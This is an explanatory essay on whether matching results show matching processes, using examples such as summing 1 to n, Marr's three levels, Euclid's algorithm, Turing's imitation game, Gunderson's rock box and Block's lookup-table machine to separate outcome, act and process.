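# Same Result, Same Process? What Matching Outcomes Show About How They Were Produced

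## What are results, acts and processes, and how can they come apart?

Two systems can produce the same result and work differently inside. A pupil and a pocket calculator both get a sum right, and a bird and an aircraft both cross a lake. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have long disagreed about how much can be learned from a matching result about how each system produced it. Michael Scriven, a philosopher who wrote on minds and machines, distinguished producing a similar result from performing the same act. The same problem arises with animals that copy one another and with neural networks that answer as people do. The terms needed to discuss it are easiest to define using arithmetic.

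### Adding the numbers from 1 to n

You can find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n by keeping a running total: 1 plus 2 makes 3, plus 3 makes 6, and so on up to n. You can also use the formula n(n+1)/2. The formula works because if you write the numbers from 1 to n in a row, and write them again underneath in reverse order, every column adds up to n + 1. There are n columns, so the two rows together add up to n(n+1), and one row is half of that.

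For n = 100 the running total needs 99 additions to reach 5,050. The formula needs one addition (100 + 1 = 101), one multiplication (100 × 101 = 10,100) and one halving. The outputs agree for every n, while the gap in the number of steps keeps growing:

| n | Steps with the running total | Steps with the formula | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 3 | 55 |
| 100 | 99 | 3 | 5,050 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 3 | 500,000,500,000 |

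A famous anecdote, possibly a legend, credits the shortcut to the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss as a schoolboy. According to Science News' *Young Gauss*, a teacher asked the class to add the numbers from 1 to 100, and the ten-year-old answered almost at once because he had noticed 50 pairs of numbers that each add up to 101. Brian Hayes surveyed five modern biographies for American Scientist's *Gauss's Day of Reckoning* and found that the four that tell the story all have Gauss forming pairs. A teacher who saw only the answer, 5,050, could not tell whether a pupil had formed pairs or added the numbers one by one.

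The *outcome*, or result, is what a performance brings about, described without saying how. Here it is the number 5,050. The *process* is the sequence of internal steps that leads from input to outcome, which is 99 additions in one case and three operations in the other. The *mechanism* is the parts that carry out the process and the way they are organised. Hayes had supposed that only someone with a computer or programmable calculator would actually add the hundred numbers one after another. A reader, Marshall Chao, wrote to American Scientist that he and a great many other Chinese students had done this on an abacus in the 1930s, taking about a minute each time. Chao's abacus and a computer running a simple loop carry out the same process with very different mechanisms.

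Two systems are *input-output equivalent* over a stated range if they give the same output for every input in that range. The formula n(n + 1)/2 returns 3 for n = −3, but a program that adds the numbers from 1 up to n returns 0, because it stops before adding anything. Or suppose a machine cannot hold any number above 9,999. The running total works up to n = 140, where the sum is 9,870, but the formula fails at n = 100, because the intermediate product 100 × 101 = 10,100 does not fit. On that machine the two methods are equivalent from 1 to 99 but not from 1 to 140, and someone who tried only small numbers would not notice the difference.

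Johnson (1971), in *Formal Aspects of Neural Modeling*, a doctoral thesis on models of the brain, described two ways to build a physical model of something. The builder can try to make the model perform the relevant operations in the same way as the original, or can treat the original as a "black box" and match only its inputs and outputs, using whatever the available materials do well. A black-box model of the brain need not resemble a brain in its structure or internal processes, and any such resemblance would be coincidental.

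### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr supplied the most widely used scheme for sorting out such comparisons. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that to understand any device that processes information, we have to describe it at three levels, and he used a supermarket cash register as his example.

The top level is what the device computes and why. A cash register does addition, which takes a pair of numbers such as 3 and 4 to the single number 7. It adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether shoppers split them into two piles and pay for each separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Marr pointed out that these conditions define addition. They do not specify how the register represents numbers or what it is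 built from.

The middle level is how the device does it. This includes a representation for the numbers and an algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, for getting from input to output. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. The choice of representation affects what is easy to see. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in Arabic numerals but hard to recognize in binary, and the reverse is true for powers of two. With Arabic numerals, the usual algorithm adds the rightmost digits first and carries when the sum exceeds 9.

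The bottom level is the hardware. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm as the wires and transistors of the cash register. Marr's stranger example was a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set for children. It plays tic-tac-toe using a more or less standard algorithm that cannot lose and that many people have programmed on ordinary computers.

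In this scheme, the running total and the formula match at the top level and differ at the middle one, and either could be done with an abacus or a computer. If one pupil uses the running total and another uses the formula, whether they "did the same thing" depends on which level is being compared.

Marr used the word "process" differently from this report. He called addition itself a process, and wrote of several algorithms "for carrying out the same process". In his usage, the running total and the formula would be one process because they compute the same thing. In the terms defined above, process belongs to his middle level and mechanism to his bottom one. Two authors who agree on every fact can therefore seem to contradict each other about whether a child and a machine share a process.

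Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, but a difference at the middle level can still show in behavior. Different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they are pushed to their limits or lack information they need. The machine with the four-digit ceiling is a simple example. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio developed two algorithms for stereo vision (matching the images from the two eyes to recover depth), both based on the same theory of what the brain computes. They gave up the first as an account of the brain, mainly because of experiments on what people see, and thought the second roughly right, mainly on the same kind of evidence.

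The person describing a system partly decides how many levels to draw, and need not choose three. In a working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) had counted four, with a separate level for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms before hardware realises them.

### How fine a description?

That decision sets the *grain*, which is how finely one describes a process. The question of whether two systems share a process has no answer until someone chooses a grain.

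The best case for this comes from computer science. People speak of "the same algorithm" written in two programming languages, but Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argued that no exact definition of this sameness exists. Their leading example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. Mathematicians call all of its versions the Euclidean algorithm, though the steps differ. Given 100 and 15, Euclid's own version keeps subtracting the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, and reaches 5 after eight subtractions. The modern textbook version replaces the larger number with the remainder after division, and takes three divisions. A third version replaces it with the distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller number, above or below (100 is 5 away from 105), and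 takes two divisions. On some inputs, the last two versions have no intermediate state in common.

Going down to the level of the machine makes the matter harder to settle. On a Turing machine, the simple computer of mathematical theory, with numbers written as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly. If the first two versions are both written for such a machine, as Blass and colleagues suggested, the difference between them disappears. The sum from 1 to 100 has the same problem. The formula takes three steps only if multiplication counts as one. A machine that multiplies by repeated addition needs one addition to make 101 and 99 more to add up a hundred 101s. That is 100 additions, one more than the running total needs, even before the halving. The contrast in the table therefore holds only at one level of detail.

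How finely we distinguish processes also depends on our purpose. A programmer short of memory will count two programs as different because one takes up far more space, while a programmer with plenty of memory will treat the difference as a detail. A mathematician who wants to apply the method in a new domain cares about the underlying idea and hardly at all about running time.

A deeper difficulty remains even for one person with one purpose. The sorting method called quicksort picks one element of a list as a pivot and divides the rest into smaller and larger. A common refinement uses the median of three elements as the pivot. Few people would call that a new algorithm, and going from three to five hardly seems to make one either. But if the sample keeps growing, the pivot eventually becomes the median of the entire list, and finding that is practically as hard as sorting the list. Each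 version seems the same as the one before it, yet the last does not seem the same as the first. This cannot happen with an exact relation of sameness, because if A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C.

Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, called the judgement that two programs are essentially the same "a subjective decision" and described two extremes. At the finest grain no two programs are ever the same, and at the coarsest any two that perform the same operation are, so "same process" means only "same outcome". *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) works between those extremes. It starts from the weaker hypothesis that there is a family of exact relations, each capturing the intuitive notion to some degree, and defines one of them for a restricted class of programs. This seems the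 right response. Blass and colleagues have a strong case against a single all-purpose notion of the same algorithm, but their argument still allows people to state a grain and get a definite answer at that grain.

The right grain for describing a process often depends on what someone wants to predict. Gauss's pairs amount to halving first and then multiplying, 50 × 101, while the formula as usually written multiplies first and then halves. For most purposes these are one method. But on the machine that cannot hold a number above 9,999, the first order returns 5,050 and the second fails, because 100 × 101 is 10,100.

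### Simulation and replication

The debate about minds and machines had its own terms for this before Marr. In 1963 the philosophers Kenneth Sayre and Frederick Crosson published *The Modeling of Mind*, a collection they hoped would get philosophers of mental acts talking to the engineers who were simulating mental behaviour. Their own chapter distinguished simulation from replication. The American philosopher Mortimer Adler drew on that chapter. In *The Challenge to the Computer*, a reprint of a text from the 1960s, Adler (2008) describes replication as the attempt to build models that operate in the same way as the human brain, and simulation as achieving "the same end result" in another way.

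Adler gave the example of aeroplanes, which simulate the flight of birds using different mechanics but obey the same laws of aerodynamics. A bird's wing lifts and propels at once, through very complex motions. According to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series from the University of Houston, the long effort to copy these motions kept people on the ground. Most early designs had flapping wings. Birds also do without a vertical tail, because they adjust their direction constantly and quickly. The early aeroplanes that copied this by leaving off the tail had no substitute for those adjustments.

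Whether aircraft fly as birds do depends on how finely we describe flight. The engineer Adrian Bejan, in a report by Inside Science, maintained that the rules of aerodynamics forced aeroplanes to solve the problem of flight in almost exactly the same way as birds. He was comparing proportions. Larger aircraft are faster and have greater range, and the mass of their engines increases with body size, much as the mass of the muscles, heart and lungs that power flight does in birds. Bejan and Adler are both right, because aircraft and birds are alike in how size, speed and engine mass go together but differ in what produces the thrust.

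The objections to replicating the brain that Adler collected from neurologists have the same ambiguity. One was that nobody yet knew enough about how the nervous system works to copy it. The other was that nerves work electrochemically and the models only electrically. The first objection applies whenever replication requires more than matching behaviour. The second applies only if replication requires matching the hardware, so a person who cares about the algorithm can dismiss it, just as Marr could dismiss the difference in hardware between the child and the cash register.

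Adler uses "simulation" only when the process is different, whereas many writers use it whenever the result is the same, whether or not the process is. The looser sense is more useful when nobody knows the process, because it does not imply a difference that nobody has established. The contrast between "simulation" and "replication" also does not apply in the debate about how people understand one another's minds. Readers of that debate generally took Jane Heal's "replication" and Robert Gordon's "simulation" to name the same process, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*.

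### Three claims that are easily run together

Someone who remarks that two systems "do the same thing" may be claiming any of the following:

1. The results match.
2. The acts are the same.
3. The processes are the same.

An *act* is something an agent does. Which act it is depends partly on the agent's intention, the procedure or the context, and never on the outcome alone. A pupil who copies 5,050 from a neighbour's page gets the same result as the neighbour but has not worked out the sum, so both the act and the process are different.

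Two people can also perform the same act by different processes. If a teacher asks for the sum by any method, a pupil who keeps a running total and a pupil who forms pairs both do what the teacher asked. If the teacher had set the task as practice in long addition, however, the pupil who formed pairs would not have done the exercise. People can also perform different acts by the same process. A cashier who totals a customer's shopping and a trainee who keys the same prices into the same register after closing time follow the same steps and get the same total, but only the cashier has charged a customer.

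Using the same process does not guarantee the same result. Two pupils may both add the numbers one at a time, but one may forget to carry when adding 68 to 2,278. If they start from the same number and neither makes a mistake, they will get the same result. But a matching result does not show that they used the same process, since two pupils who both write 5,050 may have taken 99 steps, or three, or copied the answer from a neighbour.

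## How does producing a similar result differ from performing the same act?

Scriven drew his distinction in a debate about machines and minds that the mathematician Alan Turing had started in 1950. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes a game in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine in another room and must decide which is which. The machine wins if the interrogator answers wrongly, while the person tries to help the interrogator answer correctly. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

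In the imitation game, the interrogator judges a machine only by its sentences and cannot see what produced them. A critic of the game therefore has to explain what else there is to know about a machine whose sentences pass for a person's.

### Words and their causes

One early answer was that we also need to know why the sentences appeared. In 1949, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that nobody can feel another person's emotions either, so this standard leads to solipsism, the view that a person can be sure only of their own mind.

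Mays, in *Can Machines Think?*, thought that this reply missed the point, because Jefferson was claiming that poets write sonnets because of what they think and feel. Even if those thoughts and feelings always led to a sonnet, the sonnet would not prove that they had occurred, because something else could have produced it. Mays gave the examples of a bank of relays and a regiment of monkeys at typewriters.

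Mays was right about the logic, but his two alternatives are not equally worrying. Monkeys would almost never type a sonnet, so anyone who finds one can disregard them as its source. A bank of relays built to write sonnets could produce them every day. Turing's sample conversation also goes beyond the poem, as the interrogator questions the poet about the choice of words. In *Turing Test*, a survey of fifty years of debate about the game, Saygin, Cicekli and Akman (2000) write that Turing believed such questioning could separate someone who really understands a subject from someone who has learnt it "parrot fashion".

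Mays's second example is closer to Scriven's distinction. He wrote that if a machine repeated the words "I feel toothache", we would not attach the same significance to them as when a person says them. We might suppose it had a gramophone record inside. The machine could reproduce the sounds perfectly without anyone having complained of a toothache.

### Scriven and "performatory analyses"

Suppose a machine prints "It is raining". A person who wrote this would usually be asserting it, which means presenting it as true and being answerable for it if it is false. The machine has produced a similar result, because the words are the same. In Scriven's terms, whether the machine has performed the same act is a further question, and printing the sentence again will not settle it.

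In "The Mechanical Concept of Mind", published in the journal *Mind* in 1953, Scriven concluded that a machine that behaved as people do might still not be conscious. He returned to the subject in "The Compleat Robot", a contribution to a symposium held in New York in May 1959, which Hook (1960) published with the rest of the proceedings in *Dimensions of Mind*. Sayre and Crosson reprinted the 1953 essay in their 1963 collection with a postscript by Scriven, and he wrote an addendum for another anthology, *Minds and Machines*, in 1964.

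By 1959 Scriven believed that a super-computer would eventually do better whatever people can do, according to Schick's *The Thinking Machines*, a February 1961 review of Hook's volume. Scriven saw no reason why engineers could not design machines to observe, learn, analyse, interpret information and create. He thought that machines might even make decisions more responsibly and with more sophistication than people do.

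According to Scriven, engineers would mainly need what he called *performatory analyses* of the "higher" mental functions to do this. Schick explained these as descriptions of machine computations whose linguistic counterparts people would count as signs of observing, learning and so on. An analysis of learning, for example, might describe a machine that records which methods failed on which problems, stops using those methods on similar problems, and can report the change. If a person told us they had done all this, we would say they had learnt something. An engineer told to build "a machine that learns" does not know where to start, but can start on a machine that fits this description.

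Under a performatory analysis of learning, the dispute over Scriven's distinction is about whether the analysis is complete. If it is, any machine that satisfies it learns, and it makes no sense to add that the machine only produces results similar to those of learning. But the machine may satisfy every clause and still not learn if the analysis omits something essential. Consciousness is the obvious candidate for such an omission, and Arthur Danto's reply to Scriven in the same volume, which Schick called illuminating, is titled "On Consciousness in Machines".

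Schick also tried out a vocabulary that avoids any suggestion of mental activity, for people who want to resist Scriven's conclusion. They can deny that machines understand questions, think about them or even answer them. They can say instead that machines merely record questions, perform and conclude operations, and provide answers. The difference between "answer" and "provide answers" is the difference between an act and a result. But the vocabulary doesn't prove that machines lack understanding, because it could equally describe a clerk at an enquiry desk who understands the questions.

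Judging by Adler's citations, Scriven revised his 1953 verdict and changed his mind about what machines could become. Adler cited Scriven's 1963 postscript among the writings that supported Turing's prediction. He also cited it, and referred readers to the 1964 addendum, for the materialist position, whose supporters expected advances in neurophysiology and computing to show that thought needs nothing immaterial. Scriven could change his mind without giving up the distinction between printing a sentence and asserting it, because someone can hold that the two differ and also that a machine of the right kind would one day do both.

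### Gunderson's toe-stepping game

In 1964 the American philosopher Keith Gunderson parodied Turing's game to try to show what goes wrong when only results count. Turing first described the game with a man and a woman as the hidden players and an interrogator who had to find the woman. He then let a machine take the man's place. According to Saygin and colleagues, Gunderson copied this arrangement but began with the question "Can rocks imitate?"

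In Gunderson's game, the interrogator cannot see or hear the man and the woman, and puts a foot through a small opening in the wall. One of the players steps on the interrogator's toe, and the interrogator has to work out which player is the woman from the way she steps. A box of rocks then replaces the man. When an electric eye across the opening on the man's side detects a foot, the box releases a rock onto the toe. Following Turing, we ask whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as when a man and a woman play.

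Suppose that a rock box replaces the man in the toe-stepping game, and that a toe still gets squashed and the interrogator guesses wrong just as often. By the reasoning that Gunderson attributed to Turing, we should conclude that rocks can imitate. Gunderson thought we may conclude only that someone can rig a rock box to replace a human being in the game, because "part of what things do is how they do it". The man was trying to step as a woman would, whereas the box dropped a rock because something had interrupted a beam of light.

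The example is convincing partly because Gunderson explains how the box works. We know about the electric eye before the game starts, and this makes it absurd to say that the box imitates anyone. Turing's interrogator knows nothing comparable about the machine. James Moor, a philosopher who defended Turing's game in 1976, accepted that facts about a machine's internal operation might overturn a conclusion that we had good reason to draw from its behaviour. But he thought that the critics had failed to show that we need such facts before drawing any conclusion at all, and that they were unlikely ever to succeed. Gunderson's box supports the claim that such facts might overturn a conclusion, but it gives little support to the claim that we need them first, since we routinely credit other people with imitation, jokes and lies without looking inside their heads.

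### Is one game enough?

Gunderson also objected that "thinking" covers many abilities, and that success in the imitation game is just one example. He compared Turing to a salesman who advertises a vacuum cleaner, the Swish 600, as "all-purpose" and demonstrates it by sucking up bits of dust. When the customer asks what else it does, the salesman is astonished, because sucking up dust is what vacuum cleaners are for. The customer had taken the dust as one example of what the machine could do, and had expected it to pick up paper, straw and mud as well.

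John Stevenson replied in 1976 that the imitation game is not one example in the way that dust is, because a machine that plays well must be able to do everything an interrogator can ask about in conversation. Gunderson had anticipated this reply and suggested that all those abilities together might still make a narrow range. Stevenson doubted that this answer was good enough, since the list of abilities would be impressive even if it did not exhaust human thinking.

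Stevenson has the stronger argument here. The toe-stepping game allows one kind of input, a foot, and one kind of response, so a single trick is enough to pass it and the interrogator can do nothing to expose the trick. An interrogator in Turing's game can change the subject, return to an earlier answer, or ask the player to explain a joke. Moor pointed out that the game lets the interrogator test, directly or indirectly, almost any activity that we would count as evidence of thinking, and that skill at one activity, however complex, would not be enough to pass. The conditions are also stricter than people tend to remember. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the computer program ELIZA could seem intelligent to ordinary observers for quite long periods. But those observers were not playing Turing's game, in which the interrogator knows that one of the two players is a machine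 and the machine has to succeed over many trials. A machine that managed this would give us at least a provisional reason to think it intelligent, which is all that Turing claimed on the Encyclopedia's reading.

The reply that the test is broad weakens Gunderson's vacuum cleaner comparison but does not answer his remark about how things are done. A broader test is harder to pass with a trick, so passing it tells us more. But producing the same results, however varied, is still different from performing the same act. Someone could still insist that a machine with an inhumanly large stock of prepared replies, such as Ned Block later imagined, would be like the rock box, producing the results of conversation without conversing.

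Gunderson ended with John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. Gunderson wrote that the drill outlasted Henry as a digger of tunnels, which proved that digging tunnels does not require muscles, not that the machine had them. So when two systems that work differently produce the same result, we learn that the first system's process is not the only one that can produce it.

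The steam drill is also a problem for Gunderson's slogan. He called the drill a digger, and so would most people. John Henry swung a hammer and the drill ran on steam, but both dug tunnels. The rock box also replaced a person by working in a different way, but it did not imitate. So how something is done matters much more to some acts than to others.

### Tasks and activities

In *How Would You Know if You Synthesized a Thinking Thing?*, Kary and Mahner distinguished a thing's activities from its roles and tasks. Its activities are all its processes, or changes of state. Its role in a larger process consists of its effects on the other things involved, and its tasks are the roles somebody designed it for. An internal combustion engine's activities include burning fuel and turning a crankshaft. Driving the wheels is one of its tasks, while contributing to acid rain is a role but not a task.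 The heart's activity is rhythmic contraction, through which it plays the role of pumping blood. Different things may be able to accomplish the same task or role in different ways, but they cannot perform the same activity in different ways, because the activity is the way the thing works.

Digging a tunnel is a task in this sense, so the steam drill can take it over. Burning and digestion, by contrast, are activities. Kary and Mahner agreed with several earlier writers that a computer model of a fire is not hot. They suggested, as a first attempt, that digesting something means breaking it down chemically and storing the energy in the bonds of other molecules. Many chemical factories do this, but a computer running an excellent simulation of digestion does not, because the required chemical reactions do not occur in it.

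Simulating an arithmetical problem is different from simulating a fire. The philosopher Fred Dretske argued that since a simulated hurricane does not blow down trees, a simulation of problem-solving does not solve problems. William Rapaport replied that a simulated solution to a sum is a solution to the sum. Kary and Mahner explained the difference by the kinds of thing involved. Hurricanes and trees are physical objects with physical effects, while problems and solutions are abstract, and we can work on them with any symbols whose meaning we know. If a program that simulates a schoolboy prints 5,050, it has printed the actual sum of the numbers from 1 to 100.

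We cannot tell from this scheme alone whether thinking is an activity or a task. Kary and Mahner classed thinking as an activity of the brain and computation as a task. They concluded that a computer would not be thinking even if it could predict everything they would ever do, replace them at any cocktail party and write the rest of their article. But they admitted that this classification may be controversial, and noted that some cognitive scientists regard computation as an activity in its own right. Someone who believes that thinking is whatever plays a certain role will class it as a task, like digging. Turing and his critics disagree largely about how to classify thinking, so a classification can hardly serve as a premise for either side.

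The scheme is still useful as a warning about words that we define by their effects. Kary and Mahner tried out a definition under which a thing has memory of a fact if the fact has left an identifiable trace on it. People, computer disks, blackboards and pieces of metal all meet this definition. But it doesn't specify a common mechanism, so we won't necessarily learn how a disk stores data, or how anyone remembers a childhood holiday, by studying a blackboard.

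### What makes two performances the same act?

Suppose a police officer writes "The bridge is closed" on a card and sets it up beside a road. She has told drivers that the bridge is closed. An apprentice sign-painter who makes an identical card for practice has told nobody anything. We could explain the difference by result, procedure, intention or history, but each of these gives the wrong answer in some cases.

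The two cards carry the same words, so if the result decided whether someone had made an assertion, the apprentice would have made one too. This criterion still fails if we count the cards' effects as part of the result. The officer's card makes drivers turn back, but so would the apprentice's if it fell off his van and landed upright by the road, and he would still have asserted nothing.

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave a simpler example, in which two boys rapidly contract the eyelids of their right eyes. One has an involuntary twitch, and the other is winking to a friend as a secret signal. A photograph would not show the difference. Ryle added a third boy, who parodies the second boy's clumsy wink to amuse his companions and may rehearse the parody at home in front of a mirror. The same eyelid movement can therefore be a signal, a joke, a rehearsal, or an involuntary twitch, which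 is not an act.

Judging by results can also lead us to treat two performances of the same act as different acts. If the officer had shouted to the drivers that the bridge was closed, she would have produced no card, but she would have told them the same thing.

Gunderson's slogan suggests that we should look at the procedure that produced the result. This distinguishes the wink from the twitch, since only the wink begins with a decision to send a signal. It does not distinguish the officer from the apprentice if both rule the same lines, mix the same paint and form the letters in the same order. It also separates acts that we would count as the same. If the officer had used a stencil, she would have given the same warning by a different procedure.

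Even where procedure matters, whether two procedures count as the same depends on how much detail we include. Mays compared Turing's computer with a pianola, a mechanical piano that plays from a perforated paper roll. A pianist reading a score and a pianola reading a roll follow the same procedure if we say only that a stored sequence of notes determines which strings sound and when. The procedures have little in common once we include the pianist's hands, hearing and adjustments to the hall. Anyone who denies that a pianola plays the piano as a pianist does is relying on this more detailed description.

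**Intention.** The officer meant to inform drivers and the apprentice meant to practise his lettering. This seems to be the difference we were looking for, and Mays relied on something similar. Turing had written that digital computers can "mimic" the actions of a human computer very closely, a human computer being a person who does calculations for a living. Mays objected that to mimic is to imitate on purpose. An observer who describes only the machine's behaviour is entitled to say that it resembles the behaviour of a person, and no more. (Later writers on models use "mimicry" more loosely, for any match in outward behaviour that comes from a different process, whether or not anyone intends it.)

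People often do things they do not intend. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who pumps water from a poisoned source into the cistern of a house. He is moving his arm up and down, working the pump, filling the cistern and poisoning the people in the house. Anscombe held that these are four descriptions of one action. An action may be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. If the man does not know about the poison, he fills the cistern intentionally but does not intentionally poison anyone.

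A second man might do the same pumping knowing about the poison and wanting the people dead. Judged by their intentions, the two men perform different acts. That is the right way to judge them for a court deciding a murder charge, but not for a doctor tracing how the poison reached the household, because both men poisoned the household by pumping. Having the same intention is also not enough to make two acts the same. Two officers may both intend to warn drivers about the bridge, but if one sets up her card on the wrong road, she has not warned them.

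Both men filled the cistern, but only one committed murder, so whether they did the same thing depends on how we describe their acts. Similarly, whether two processes are the same depends on the level of detail at which we compare them.

We might instead ask where the performance came from. If a loudspeaker announces that the bridge is closed, we treat the words as the assertion of the person who recorded them. Richard Purtill, another critic of Turing's game, took this view of computers in 1971, describing the game as a battle of wits between the questioner and the programmer in which the computer is not essential. Mays argued similarly that when machines program other machines, the chain must lead back to a machine that a human programmed.

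Adler also thought that whether a machine's conversation is evidence of thought depends on how the machine came to be able to converse. He held that a machine that could converse as people do would have the power of conceptual thought, however much its workings differed from ours, because conversation is our justification for crediting people with that power. But he meant this to apply only to what he called robots, which start with a few fixed connections, as infants do, and then learn a language from experience. He excluded any computer whose programmer had determined its performance in advance, even if it conversed just as well.

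This works well for the loudspeaker, because somebody chose its every word, but less well when a machine's behaviour goes beyond what its makers had in mind. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, observed at the symposium of 1959 that some machines could already write part of their own programs and revise their behaviour based on success and failure. Schick reported that such machines might come to behave in ways their designers never anticipated. It is odd to say that a programmer asserted a sentence she neither wrote nor foresaw. Likewise, a child who learnt from her mother that seven eights are fifty-six is making her own assertion when she says so in class.

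Copying is a harder case for Adler's condition. Suppose that one of his robots spends ten years learning English, and an engineer then copies the state of all its connections into a second machine of the same design. The two machines now give the same replies by the same internal steps, but the second has learnt nothing from experience. If history decides whether a machine means what it says, only the first can mean "Good morning" when it says it. This would be a strange conclusion, because the machines differ only in their past.

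Some philosophers would reply that the resemblance between the two robots is irrelevant because neither is alive. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010) argues that only living creatures literally have psychological states, and that a creature's biological nature affects the psychological significance of what it does. On this view, a robot could move and speak exactly as an animal or a person does without its movements having the same meaning. Mays also thought that we might want separate words for people produced by nature and people produced by engineers, even if nobody could tell them apart by their behaviour, but he defended this only as useful and perhaps socially necessary. In 1973, P. H. Millar took the opposite view, that we should let any being, whether a Martian or a machine, show its intelligence through behaviour that suits its own aims. Even if life is necessary for asserting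 or winking, it is clearly not necessary for every act, since we can say that a steam drill dug a tunnel without first deciding whether it is alive.

I doubt whether any formula would combine the four criteria for all cases.

What counts as performing an act depends on the act. Digging is defined mostly by its result and winking by the intention behind it. Doing a sum by long addition requires following that procedure, and whether signing a name is forgery depends partly on whose name it is.

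### The same steps without the same act

The example of Turing's human computer shows how much performing the same act can differ from following the same process. Mays described what it takes for a machine to "mimic" such a person. A programmer asks the person how he adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides, codes the answers as a table of instructions, and puts the program into the machine. If the person has described his method correctly, the machine then goes through the same steps he does. They share a process at the level of the instruction table because the programmer copied it from the person to the machine.

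Mays still denied that the machine was mimicking anyone, because it had no purpose. A philosopher who accepts the thesis of *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* could go further and deny that it thinks about the numbers at all. Neither denial gives us any reason to doubt that the steps are the same. People can also perform the same act through different steps, as the two pupils did with the teacher's sum.

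We therefore cannot learn whether a machine shares a process with a person by arguing about whether it "really" asserts, imitates or calculates. That depends on the steps each follows, and those steps have effects whatever we call them. Suppose a payroll clerk always rounds overtime down when he should round it to the nearest hour, and a programmer copies his method exactly. The program will underpay the same employees by the same amounts, whether or not anyone calls what it does calculating.

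## Could something behave perfectly and still lack the process?

A programmer who copies a clerk's method gets the clerk's results, including the mistakes. Some philosophers have thought that we can also infer the process from the results, at least in conversation. They hold that a machine must have the right kind of process inside if it would respond sensibly to anything anyone said to it. This claim covers every possible input, including questions nobody asks, so a machine that gets through one conversation by luck does not refute it.

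Different processes can both be of the right kind. Keeping a running total and using the formula n(n+1)/2 are both ways of working out the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. Suppose a school pins up a printed list of these sums for every n from 1 to 1,000. A pupil who finds 100 on the list and reads off 5,050 will be right every time within that range without working anything out. The main objection to the claim about conversation uses a list like this, enlarged to cover everything that anyone could type in an hour.

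### What Turing's test claims

Turing did not claim that a machine that passes his test works as people do. He asked whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this a very strong objection to the test, but thought it would not matter if somebody built a machine that played the imitation game satisfactorily. Block points out in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* that Turing thereby gave up any claim that a thinking machine must be able to pass, and kept only the claim that passing is enough to count as thinking.

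The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several meanings of "enough". It may mean that nothing without intelligence could possibly pass. It may mean that a pass settles the matter once we add other things we know about the world. Or it may mean only that a pass makes intelligence more probable, and that passing longer tests with more expert interrogators makes it more probable still. This last reading fits Turing's remarks in a 1952 BBC discussion, which *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) quotes. Turing wanted a jury to judge many times and sometimes to face a real man, so that its members could not simply answer "machine" every time.

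Behaviour is a guarantee only on the first reading. Turing probably did not accept that reading, but it fits behaviourism, the view that having a mind consists in behaving, or tending to behave, in certain ways.

### A machine that looks everything up

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, raised this objection in the preface to *Automata Studies* (1956). They wrote that someone could, in principle, design a machine with a preset response to every possible stimulus. "With a suitable dictionary", it would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but would not fit our ordinary idea of it.

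*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes how such a machine would answer. Suppose the test lasts an hour. A typist can make only a limited number of keystrokes in that time, and the keyboard has a limited number of keys, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A team of programmers lists them all and throws out every one in which the second party's replies make no sense. The machine stores the rest.

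When the interrogator types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that conversation. After the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It repeats this until the hour is up.

Block also described a version that stores a branching tree, which avoids recording the same openings repeatedly. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to everything the interrogator might type next, and so on. To keep the replies consistent, they imagine a particular person. Block chose his Aunt Bertha (Aunt Bubbles in his later retelling), whose nephew has brought her to a teletype to answer silly questions. If the interrogator begins by asking her to explain general relativity, the stored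 reply refers the question to her nephew, the professor. If the interrogator then types gibberish, the stored reply is that her nephew had warned her about weird messages. An interrogator who asks the same question twice reaches a different branch the second time, so the programmers can have her complain that she has already answered.

Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun for exactly that conversation.

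Block admitted that he had not quite shown that the machine could match a real person reply for reply. Pruss (2024) gives a version of the argument that does show this. Suppose that, for every possible course of questioning up to some fixed length, there is a fact about what a woman called Alice would answer next. Then a finite list of all those answers is possible, even if nobody knows them. A machine with that list would reply exactly as Alice would, so the two would be input-output equivalent over conversations up to that length.

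Block used the machine to defend a doctrine he called *psychologism*, which holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could be alike in everything they do, would do and can do, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all.

Under psychologism, creatures who think differently from us can still be intelligent. Block imagined that we meet Martians, trade with them and enjoy their films, and then learn that their minds process information very differently from ours. He thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide that they had never been intelligent. Psychologism denies that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour is intelligent, but it doesn't settle how many other ways would count.

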